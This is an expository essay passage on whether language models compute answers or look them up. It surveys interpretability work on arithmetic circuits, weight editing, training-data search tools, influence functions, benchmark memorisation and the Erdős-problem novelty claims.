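Differences between the models can't explain why Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics while Kantamneni and Tegmark found an algorithm. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, and each also studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Their choice of problems may explain part of the difference in results. Nikankin and colleagues included all four operations and, in Llama, numbers up to 1,000, while Kantamneni and Tegmark mostly studied addition of numbers below 100. On three of the five other tasks Kantamneni and Tegmark tested, including division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general-purpose approximation of the same size, so the models may also represent numbers in other ways.

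More of the conflict probably comes from what each group measured. One looked at individual neurons and the other at patterns spread across the whole residual stream, and the two descriptions can fit the same network. A neuron that responds to even numbers responds to one side of the circle for T = 2, and a neuron for results between 150 and 180 responds to a stretch of the line. The neurons could even be how the network carries out the rotation. Adding two angles x and y requires products, as in

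cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

GPT-J's MLP blocks can't multiply two inputs directly, so they would have to approximate such products with many neurons, each covering some of the cases.

Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues regard features based on circles as only part of a larger and looser mechanism. An investigator could test this by rotating the T = 10 part of one number's state by a tenth of a turn, which should raise the answer's last digit by 1. If GPT-J follows the Clock algorithm, the rotation should have this effect for nearly every sum the model gets right. If GPT-J relies on loosely connected rules, the rotation should fail wherever the rules for the new digits are missing or weak.

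The paths in Claude resemble both accounts. Their features look like heuristics, and they separate rough size from the last digit much as the line and the circle for T = 10 do. This result can't settle the dispute, because Claude is a different model and Lindsey and colleagues used a different method. But the dispute has limited bearing on the question of lookup or computation. The accounts differ on which procedure the models use, but none describes a model that relies on a separate stored answer for each sum.

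### Removing weights that few texts use

The sceptic could accept this but reply that recall and reasoning are still two ends of a scale. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, claim to have found such a scale in a model's weights. They used curvature, which measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights change in a particular direction. For a single memorised passage, curvature is high in some directions because a small change can ruin the recitation. Different passages depend on different directions, so this curvature mostly averages out over many texts, while directions that many texts use still have high average curvature. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected to find memorised passages in the directions with low average curvature.

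They ran about 20 million tokens of text through OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training text is public. For each weight matrix W in the MLP blocks, they recorded the inputs and how the prediction error depended on the outputs. They then split the matrix into pieces:

W = Σ_ij C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

Here v_j is a direction in the inputs and u_i is a direction in the outputs. The estimated curvature of each piece is λ_i μ_j, where μ_j measures how strongly the text activates v_j and λ_i measures how strongly the error depends on u_i. In three of the model's 32 layers, they kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did not need a list of passages to remove, although they used some memorised passages to choose the layers.

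| Task | Share of the original score that remained (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning without numbers | 95–106 |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99 |
| Questions about facts from memory | 74–86 |
| Arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

The damage to arithmetic was quite specific. In a word problem that required adding 20, 80 and 160 sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. On MMLU-Pro, the mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while the computer science score stayed at about 26 per cent.

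This could mean that the model had memorised its sums. Merullo and colleagues mention this possibility, but they also suggest that arithmetic may need precise calculations in directions the model rarely uses for other text. Their results on facts support this caution. Accuracy hardly changed on common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by as much as 78 per cent on the least common, such as who runs a company. Both kinds of fact are stored, so the scale measures how widely the model uses a direction, not whether the direction holds a stored answer. The edit can therefore leave a stored fact intact if it appears in many texts, and damage a procedure for adding if sums are rare in ordinary text.

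The sizes of the drops don't show whether the model computes sums or looks them up, either. Arithmetic kept about two-thirds or more of its score while recitation almost disappeared, so the model probably doesn't store sums the way it stores long passages, but it could still store them the way it stores common facts. The arithmetic and logic scores are also hard to compare, because a small error makes an exact sum wrong, while some of the logic questions have only two possible answers. On a true-or-false test, where guessing scores about 50 per cent, a fall from 60 to 57 per cent keeps 95 per cent of the score but only 70 per cent of the lead over guessing.

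Since OLMo-2's training text is public, an investigator could count how often each sum occurs in it and see which sums the edit damages. If the model stored sums one by one, accuracy should fall most on the rare ones, as it does for rare facts. If the edit damaged a shared step, such as the one for last digits 6 and 9, accuracy should fall on all the sums that use it, however common they are.

### When every component is a lookup

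Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, put the idea in its most general form. They write the output of every attention head and MLP block as

φ(S) U

S holds the scores for how well the current state matches each key. The function φ turns these scores into weights, and the component takes the weighted sum of the values U. In an MLP block, each neuron supplies one key and one value, as Geva and colleagues proposed in 2020. Nikankin and colleagues describe their heuristics the same way, as does *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), which compares arithmetic in symbols, text and code. If a whole transformer consists of such lookups, its computation may seem to be just a long series of them.

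Chen and colleagues instead use the shared form to trace how components affect one another. If the weights φ(S) are fixed at their values for a particular prompt, an investigator can divide the credit for an answer among earlier components, all the way back to the words of the prompt. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the estimated strength of a component's connections agreed well with the damage from cutting them (within-layer rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96).

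In GPT-2 small, the method also recovered the main steps in the puzzle about John and Mary. The model works out which name to give by a rule that applies to any two names, and every component that takes part has the form φ(S) U. Every component involved in recalling that Paris is the capital of France also has this form, so we can't use the form to tell whether a model looked up a whole answer.

The word "lookup" also covers different things in attention heads and MLP blocks. In an attention head, the keys and values come from the prompt, so the head may be reading from a store that did not exist before the user typed the question. In an MLP block, training fixes the values, but the block usually blends many of them. A single MLP block with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs, so having the form of a lookup puts almost no limit on what it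 can compute.

Researchers who describe an MLP block as a store don't agree on what its entries are. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing knowledge in transformers, describes two readings. One treats each neuron as an entry. The other treats the activity of all the neurons together as a single key, which the output matrix turns into a value. Under the second reading, a pattern of activity that never occurred in training still produces a value, whereas a lookup table in the sense used here would have no entry for it.

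### Which answer, and for which cases

Someone who multiplies 47 by 86 on paper may look up four products from memory: 4 × 8 is 32, 4 × 6 is 24, 7 × 8 is 56 and 7 × 6 is 42. They then compute the answer by adding 3,200, 240, 560 and 42 to get 4,042. Another person may have memorised 4,042 and look up the whole answer. The sceptic is right that the calculation contains lookups, but the two people still differ, because only the first could multiply 47 by 87 in the same way.

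The question has a definite answer once the investigator specifies which result it is about and which cases the method must cover. When Claude adds 36 and 59, it uses both lookup and computation, but for different results. It gets the last digit, 5, from a table of one-digit sums. It gets the full answer, 95, from a procedure that also covers other sums of two-digit numbers, at least on the paths that Lindsey and colleagues traced.

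A lookup can also involve computation, as in Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine. It stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. After each remark from the user, it searches for a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and gives the next line. This search procedure works for every stored conversation, but the machine still looks up its replies, because somebody has already written them all. If including a lookup step made addition a lookup, then including a search step would make Blockhead's replies computed. Block used the example to argue that intelligence depends not only on a system's behaviour but also on how the system produces it.

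In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), Gallistel and King offer a way to measure the difference. They call a procedure compact if specifying it takes far less information than writing out the table of its answers. A table of the 10,000 sums of numbers up to 99 takes about 76,000 bits. The 500 entries for rough totals and last digits take about 2,400 bits, plus the bits needed for the rule that combines them. The gap grows quickly with longer numbers and is enormous for the ten-digit sums counted earlier.

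The sceptic is right that compactness is a matter of degree. A rule might cover 100 cases, or 25, or 3, and nobody can say exactly where a set of narrow rules becomes a table. A bag of heuristics could lie almost anywhere in this range, depending on how narrow its rules are. But an investigator can still report how many cases share each stored item, and that number is a better guide to how the model will handle a new case than a verdict of "lookup" or "computation".

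Beckmann and Queloz also replace the yes-or-no question with degrees, in their case degrees of understanding. On their account, a model has conceptual understanding when it connects different descriptions of the same thing, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "San Francisco's most famous landmark". It understands the state of the world when it connects such concepts through facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. It has principled understanding when it stops relying on separate memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. They point out that networks typically become simpler inside during grokking, when they switch from stored answers to a general method.

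Someone who doubts that models understand anything could still accept this as a ranking of mechanisms by how much they unify. The Clock algorithm would rank high because one operation covers every sum. A table of sums would rank low, and a bag of heuristics would fall somewhere in between. Recalling a fact, such as which country the Colosseum is in, wouldn't rank higher just because it involves many components.

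A model can also use lookup and computation in parallel, so some answers can't be classified as either one alone, even after the investigator has specified the result and the cases. Claude reached "Austin" both through Texas and by a direct link from Dallas, so it both worked out the answer and looked it up. Lookup and computation are still different in such a case, but an investigator can at most estimate how much each contributed.

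## How the choice of reference corpus changes the verdict

To estimate how much of an answer a model looked up, an investigator has to know what the model could have looked up. Investigators usually search a reference corpus for the answer, but an answer missing from one corpus may be present in another. The verdict on the same answer from the same model can therefore change from computed to looked up, or the reverse, when the investigator uses a different corpus.

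### One answer and three stores

In an invented example, a model receives the prompt "The ferry leaves Marrow at 9:40 and takes 35 minutes. It arrives at" and correctly continues with "10:15". An investigator checks this answer against three reference corpora.

The first store is a table of four-word runs, so it uses only the last three words of the prompt. In its corpus, "10:15" follows "It arrives at" most often, because many websites copied the same sentence about a commuter train. The second store uses the model's full training text. It finds the longest run of words at the end of the prompt that also occurs in that text, and returns the word that follows it there. That run is "35 minutes. It arrives at", from a story about a bus, and the next word is "7:20". For the third store, the investigator also accepts passages in the training text that give the same information in other words,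 and finds a timetable with the line "Marrow dep. 9.40, Skell arr. 10.15".

| Store | What it matches | Proposed answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-word table | a commuter train | 10:15 | looked up |
| Full training text, word for word | a bus | 7:20 | computed |
| Full training text with paraphrases | the ferry's timetable | 10:15 | looked up |

The model did the same thing each time. The first verdict is a coincidence. The second store draws on more text and a longer stretch of the prompt, yet it loses the match, so a richer store does not always make a verdict of lookup more likely. The third shows that the answer was available to the model, but the model may still have added 35 minutes to 9:40. If it answers "10:22" when the investigator changes the departure to 9:47, a time at which no ferry sails, it has a procedure for such sums, but it may still have recalled the timetable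 for the 9:40 ferry.

### What Scott's store leaves out

Scott accepts this point for ordinary text but is less cautious about code. His store covered about 85 per cent of the tokens in ordinary text but about 63 per cent of those in code, so about 37 per cent of the code tokens counted as composed. He explains the drop by saying that models compute code rather than retrieve it.

The store may be worse at predicting code. Its n-gram tables use at most the last three tokens, but in a program the next token often depends on something much further back, such as which bracket is still open. Suppose a prompt defines a variable called "total_price" near the top of a function and ends with the word "return". The copying rule looks for an earlier "return" in the prompt and finds none, so it proposes nothing. If the model continues with "total_price" and no table proposes it, the token counts as composed,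 even though the model may only have copied the name from the prompt. Programmers also choose their own names, so a run of tokens from one program is less likely to recur in another.

To separate the two explanations, Scott could build one store from prose and another from the same amount of code, test each on both kinds of text, and then repeat the test with larger stores. If coverage of code rose towards 85 per cent as he added code, the gap was due to the store. He would also need to measure the baseline with mismatched candidate sets separately for prose and code, because 540 candidates may contain the right token by chance more often in prose. If a gap still remained, computation would be a better explanation than it is now, though the model might also have stored long stretches of code that short runs can't capture.

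A similar problem arises with the Pythia models, whose composed share grows with size. Scott takes this as a sign that bigger models compute more, but bigger models also memorise more. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of several sizes on the same 33.6 billion tokens and counted the 50-token passages whose second half each model could produce exactly from the first. The count rose from 76,648 for the smallest model, with about 350 million parameters, to 175,813 for one with 2.8 billion. Scott's tables use too few tokens to identify a recited passage, so many of its tokens could count as composed.

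All the Pythia models were trained on the Pile, which dates from 2020, so an investigator could compare passages from the Pile with similar writing from later years, using the same store for both. If the composed share grew with model size only on the older passages, memorised text would explain the growth. If it grew equally on the newer ones, memorised passages could not explain it, although the models could still have memorised old facts and stock phrases that recur in new writing. The investigator could also search the Pile for the largest model's composed tokens, each with a long stretch of the preceding text.

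### Searching the whole training text

Such searches are now practical. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that covers 5 trillion tokens and answers in milliseconds. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the occurrences of a phrase are next to one another in this list, so the engine can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search. With 5 trillion positions, this takes about 42 steps.

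The engine can also predict the next token from the longest match available, as the second store in the ferry example does. Its prediction matches the actual text 47 per cent of the time. Scott's coverage measures agreement with a model's output instead, so the two figures can't be compared. But the method has no fixed limit on how much of the prompt it can use, which removes one of the main weaknesses of Scott's tables.

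To know what a particular model could have stored, an investigator needs that model's own training text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the text behind its OLMo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used infini-gram to build a tool that searches all of it, which for the largest of these models means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the data from the final stages of training. Given a response from the model, the tool

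- finds each run of tokens that occurs word for word in the training text and isn't part of a longer such run;
- keeps the most distinctive runs, which are those with the lowest product of their tokens' overall frequencies, up to one for every 20 tokens of the response;
- retrieves up to 10 documents for each run and ranks them by how well they match the prompt and response.

OLMo correctly solved a problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. One step in its solution calculated the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 10!/(4! × 6!) = 210. A search of the training data found this step word for word in the data from the last stage of training.

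Like any match, this one doesn't show whether the model recalled the 210, and one matching step doesn't show that the rest of the solution was available. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the output. Many of the documents are also only loosely relevant. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate relevance from 0 to 3, the top-ranked document scored 1.82 on average.

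Full access helps more when a search finds nothing. A miss in Scott's store may only mean that the store is small, while a miss in the complete training text means that the model never trained on those exact words. It may still have trained on a slightly different version. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) renamed variables and functions in pieces of code and then tried to trace each piece to its source. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke the match into short runs that many documents share, and OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. Any store that matches exact tokens would have the same problem, which may partly explain Scott's low coverage of code.

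Facts are also hard to trace with string searches, because a text can use many names for the same thing. An article about the quarterback Josh Allen may call his team "the Buffalo Bills", "Buffalo" or "the team", and may also use "Buffalo" for the city. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labels about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million people, places and other entities in the English Wikipedia. The labels come from Wikipedia's own links, a program that decides which entity a name refers to, and another that works out what phrases like "the team" stand for. The paper then trains 12 models of up to a billion parameters on the labelled text.

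Searching by label worked better than searching by string for 66 to 80 per cent of entities, depending on the string method. Even in long lists of results, more than 97 per cent of the passages found by label were about the right entity, compared with as few as 27 per cent of those found by string. An investigator could use labels to filter out two-hop questions whose first term and answer occur together, including in passages that refer to an entity only as "the team". The models are small and trained only on Wikipedia, so the method doesn't yet show what a large commercial model could have stored. Some mentions may also count more than others, since Gottesman and colleagues found that models learned facts better from text that named the entities explicitly.

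### Reciting text that the corpus does not contain

Even a search of the complete training text can miss something a model has memorised. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues identified passages their models could complete, deleted them from the training text and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40 per cent of the deleted passages exactly.

The deletion had removed only exact copies of the 50 tokens. When the researchers searched the original training text for variants of a few randomly chosen surviving passages, they found near-copies of every one. They also tried a stricter rule, which deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a run of five tokens with one of the passages. Models trained after this deletion completed about 1 per cent of the passages. These were mostly easy to continue, such as a list that counts in Roman numerals, whereas those that survived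 the weaker rule had included famous quotations.

So a miss can mean at least two things. The model may have stored the text from a near-copy, which is lookup, or it may have continued a pattern learned elsewhere, which is a procedure like the drawing commands that Dentan and colleagues found. A choice about how to search cut the share of surviving passages from 40 per cent to 1 per cent, so an investigator who reports that an answer was absent from the training text should say which search rule they used. Developers use different rules. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues note that when GPT-4's developers checked for test questions in the training data, they looked for shared runs of 50 characters, while Llama 3's developers looked for runs of 8 tokens.

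They also showed that someone could exploit the gap deliberately. They took a post about tokens that was too recent for their models to have seen and created as many as 2,000 altered copies, replacing about half of the tokens in each with random ones. After fine-tuning on such copies, even a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters could recite the original. No document in the fine-tuning data contained the whole post, but the model had pieced it together. Reciting it is still lookup in the sense used here, because the model had stored that particular text.

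### Documents that show the method

The opposite error is to find the answer in the training text and conclude that the model recalled it. To avoid this, an investigator would need to know which documents affected the answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated this for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Removing each document in turn and retraining the model would be far too expensive, so they used an approximation called an influence function:

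influence of document x = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here f is the log-probability the model gives its response, and L(x) is its loss on document x. ∇ lists the rates at which a quantity changes as each weight changes, and H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. −H⁻¹∇L(x) estimates how the weights would shift if document x counted slightly more in training. Multiplying this shift by ∇f gives the estimated change in the response's log-probability.

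The researchers scored 5 million documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. A typical factual question was about the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points, and the models wrote out their steps. The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question to see if they contained the answer. For the smaller model, they found the answer for 55 per cent of the factual questions and 7.4 per cent of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero.

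The answers to the reasoning questions were often available elsewhere. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of other documents in the sample found answers to individual steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3. A coverage test would count those steps as lookup, although the documents containing them had little estimated influence. The influential documents for the slope questions often gave the formula, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), or a short program to compute it. In the larger model, at least one such document was in the top 100 for all 20 slope questions. A document that raised the probability of the response to one slope question also tended to do so for the others.

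The absence of answers is the weaker half of this evidence, because the most common answers may have no influential document. If 100,000 documents contain 7 − 4 = 3, removing one would change almost nothing, even if the model recalled 3 from a table. One of the factual questions was the year in which the Beinecke Library opened, and if only three documents give that year, removing one could weaken the model's memory of it. The influence score also covers the entire response, so a document may rank high because it helps to predict phrases like "First, let's evaluate the expression". Computing the influence on the digits alone would be a more precise test.

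The shared influence of the formula documents is harder to explain as lookup, because a page that gives only the formula doesn't contain the answer for a particular pair of points. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the correlation between questions comes from the format of the written steps, but the correlation was mostly absent for similar-looking questions that needed no reasoning.

A larger worry is that they scored only a sample of 2.5 billion tokens. The documents that mattered most for reasoning may be rare ones outside the sample, in which case the models might depend on stored answers. They consider this unlikely for sums as simple as theirs, partly because the influential documents they did find were so relevant. They say a model may well retrieve the answer to a reasoning question when that test question appears often enough in its training data.

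### When the training text is secret

Most developers don't publish their training text, so outsiders must search a substitute, such as a copy of the public web. If they find the answer there, the model may have seen it. A failed search is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because the developer may have used licensed books, private data or text written by other models. Outsiders can avoid the problem by asking questions written after the model's release or newly generated at random by a program. They can also look for behaviour that only memory could explain.

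Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested models for memorization by giving them only the beginnings of mathematics problems. Nobody could work out the rest of a question from the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", exactly as in MATH-500, a widely used test, and then gave the right answer, 7. The figures below are the percentages of problems that two models completed word for word when given the first 60 per cent of each.

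| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 |

Llama's results and the two 2025 test sets, which are newer than Qwen2.5, provide baselines for how often a model can guess the rest of a problem. Given the first 80 per cent of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen completed 17 per cent of the problems exactly and Llama 10 per cent, so short endings are sometimes guessable. Guessing at that rate can't explain how Qwen completed more than half of MATH-500, so Qwen must have trained on many of those problems or on close copies. Qwen completed almost none of Minerva Math, which dates from 2022, so a test's age alone doesn't show that a model has memorised it.

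These completions show that Qwen recalled the questions, but not necessarily the answers. Given 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it answered 53.6 per cent of them correctly, almost the same share as it completed exactly. It may have stored the solutions too, or it may have recalled each question and then solved it. An investigator could test this by supplying the full question with 2³⁶ in place of 2²⁴, which changes the answer from 7 to 8. If Qwen still answered 7, it would probably be recalling the original solution.

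The finding cast doubt on some surprising claims about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its answers. Several groups had reported that Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers, which seemed to mean that almost any training could bring out its ability to reason. Wu, Zhang and colleagues got the same result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not with Llama. They also found that much of the apparent gain came from the format of the test questions. The usual dialogue format lowered the untrained model's score, and training largely restored it to the model's original score without that format.

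To rule out memorisation, they wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. Qwen improved steadily on these when trained with correct rewards, and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, the improvement was small and unstable, and it faded as the expressions got longer. With inverted rewards, performance collapsed. They conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers, not reason better.

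The paper's account of the mechanism leaves room for another explanation of the gains on MATH-500. The training method discourages any update that changes a token's probability by more than 20 per cent of its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which it can never reach, so random rewards push it upwards on balance. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the pushes roughly cancel out. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model is already confident about. Qwen could be confident on MATH-500 because it had memorised the answers or because it found the problems easy. Results on the new sums can't separate these causes, because long expressions with answers like 6490.42220471333 are neither familiar nor easy. Newly written word problems that Qwen answers just as confidently would separate them. Either way, the gains on MATH-500 are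 poor evidence of better reasoning, and the gains from correct rewards on the new sums are better evidence.

### The Erdős problems

In October 2025, a mistake about a reference corpus became a public controversy. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems left unsolved by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and marks each as open or solved. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted the post. On the website, "open" means only that Bloom knows of no paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that already contained solutions.

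According to Sawhney and Sellke's chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the same work located published solutions to 10 problems and partial progress on 10 others. At the end of that month, 685 of the 1,105 problems on Bloom's list were marked open. Marcus reports that Sébastien Bubeck, whose posts had added to the confusion, later said he had been excited about how GPT-5 helps researchers navigate existing knowledge. The list was a poor reference corpus for judging whether a solution was new, because it was missing papers that had been in print for years.

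When a model produces a published solution, it may have found the paper with a search tool, recalled the solution from its weights, or worked it out again. The tool's log would show whether the model searched. A search isn't evidence of what the weights contain, but it can still involve computation, because the model may have to recognise that a paper which states the problem differently still solves it. If the model didn't search, the paper's existence doesn't establish whether the model recalled the solution or rederived it.

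Problem 333 is an example of this uncertainty. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto, a student, and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 to produce a proof, which Barreto posted on Christmas morning of 2025 as the first fully autonomous solution by a language model. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. The solution was therefore not new, but GPT-5.2 may still have found its proof independently rather than recalled it. Comparing the two proofs step by step would give some evidence, because shared arbitrary choices would make recall more likely.

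A few days later, the same pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody found an earlier proof. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, the result was not in the literature, although people had found similar results with similar proofs. The model may therefore have adapted a stored method to a new case. That would be computation by the definition used here, since the proof wasn't available to recall, but adapting a method takes less invention than devising a new one.

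Any claim that a solution is new depends on how hard people have looked for an earlier one. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind used its Gemini model to go through 700 problems marked open. Quanta Magazine reports that the team solved four and found old solutions to nine more. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) appears to describe the same work and gives the same total of 13 problems, but it counts five solutions as seemingly new and eight as old.

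The same survey counts the entries in a community record of AI work on Erdős problems, with data up to the end of June 2026. In about 60 cases, an AI system produced a result without significant human help and nobody had identified comparable literature. In about 25 others, people identified such literature only afterwards. So roughly 30 per cent of the results that initially looked new had a published counterpart, and further searches could raise that share. Many other entries were literature searches from the start. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, such searches made up most of the help that AI tools had given with the first 100 or so problems marked as solved after October 2025.

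An answer that is new to the literature is therefore not the same as an answer that was computed. The sum of two random 30-digit numbers is almost certainly new to the literature, and any computer can work it out. A student who proves Pythagoras's theorem without having seen a proof has computed something that has been in print for centuries. Novelty is still evidence of computation, because a model can't recall a proof that nobody had written down. A published solution is much weaker evidence of recall. As with o1's puzzles, though, a long written proof doesn't show what the network can compute in a single prediction.

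The clearest case against recall is the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample to the answer Erdős proposed in 1946. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians had generally believed that Erdős was right, so the literature would have led a model that relied on recall towards the wrong answer. Nine mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper, and others soon improved on the result. The proof uses tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. The model could have recalled each tool from its training text, but not the way the proof combines them.
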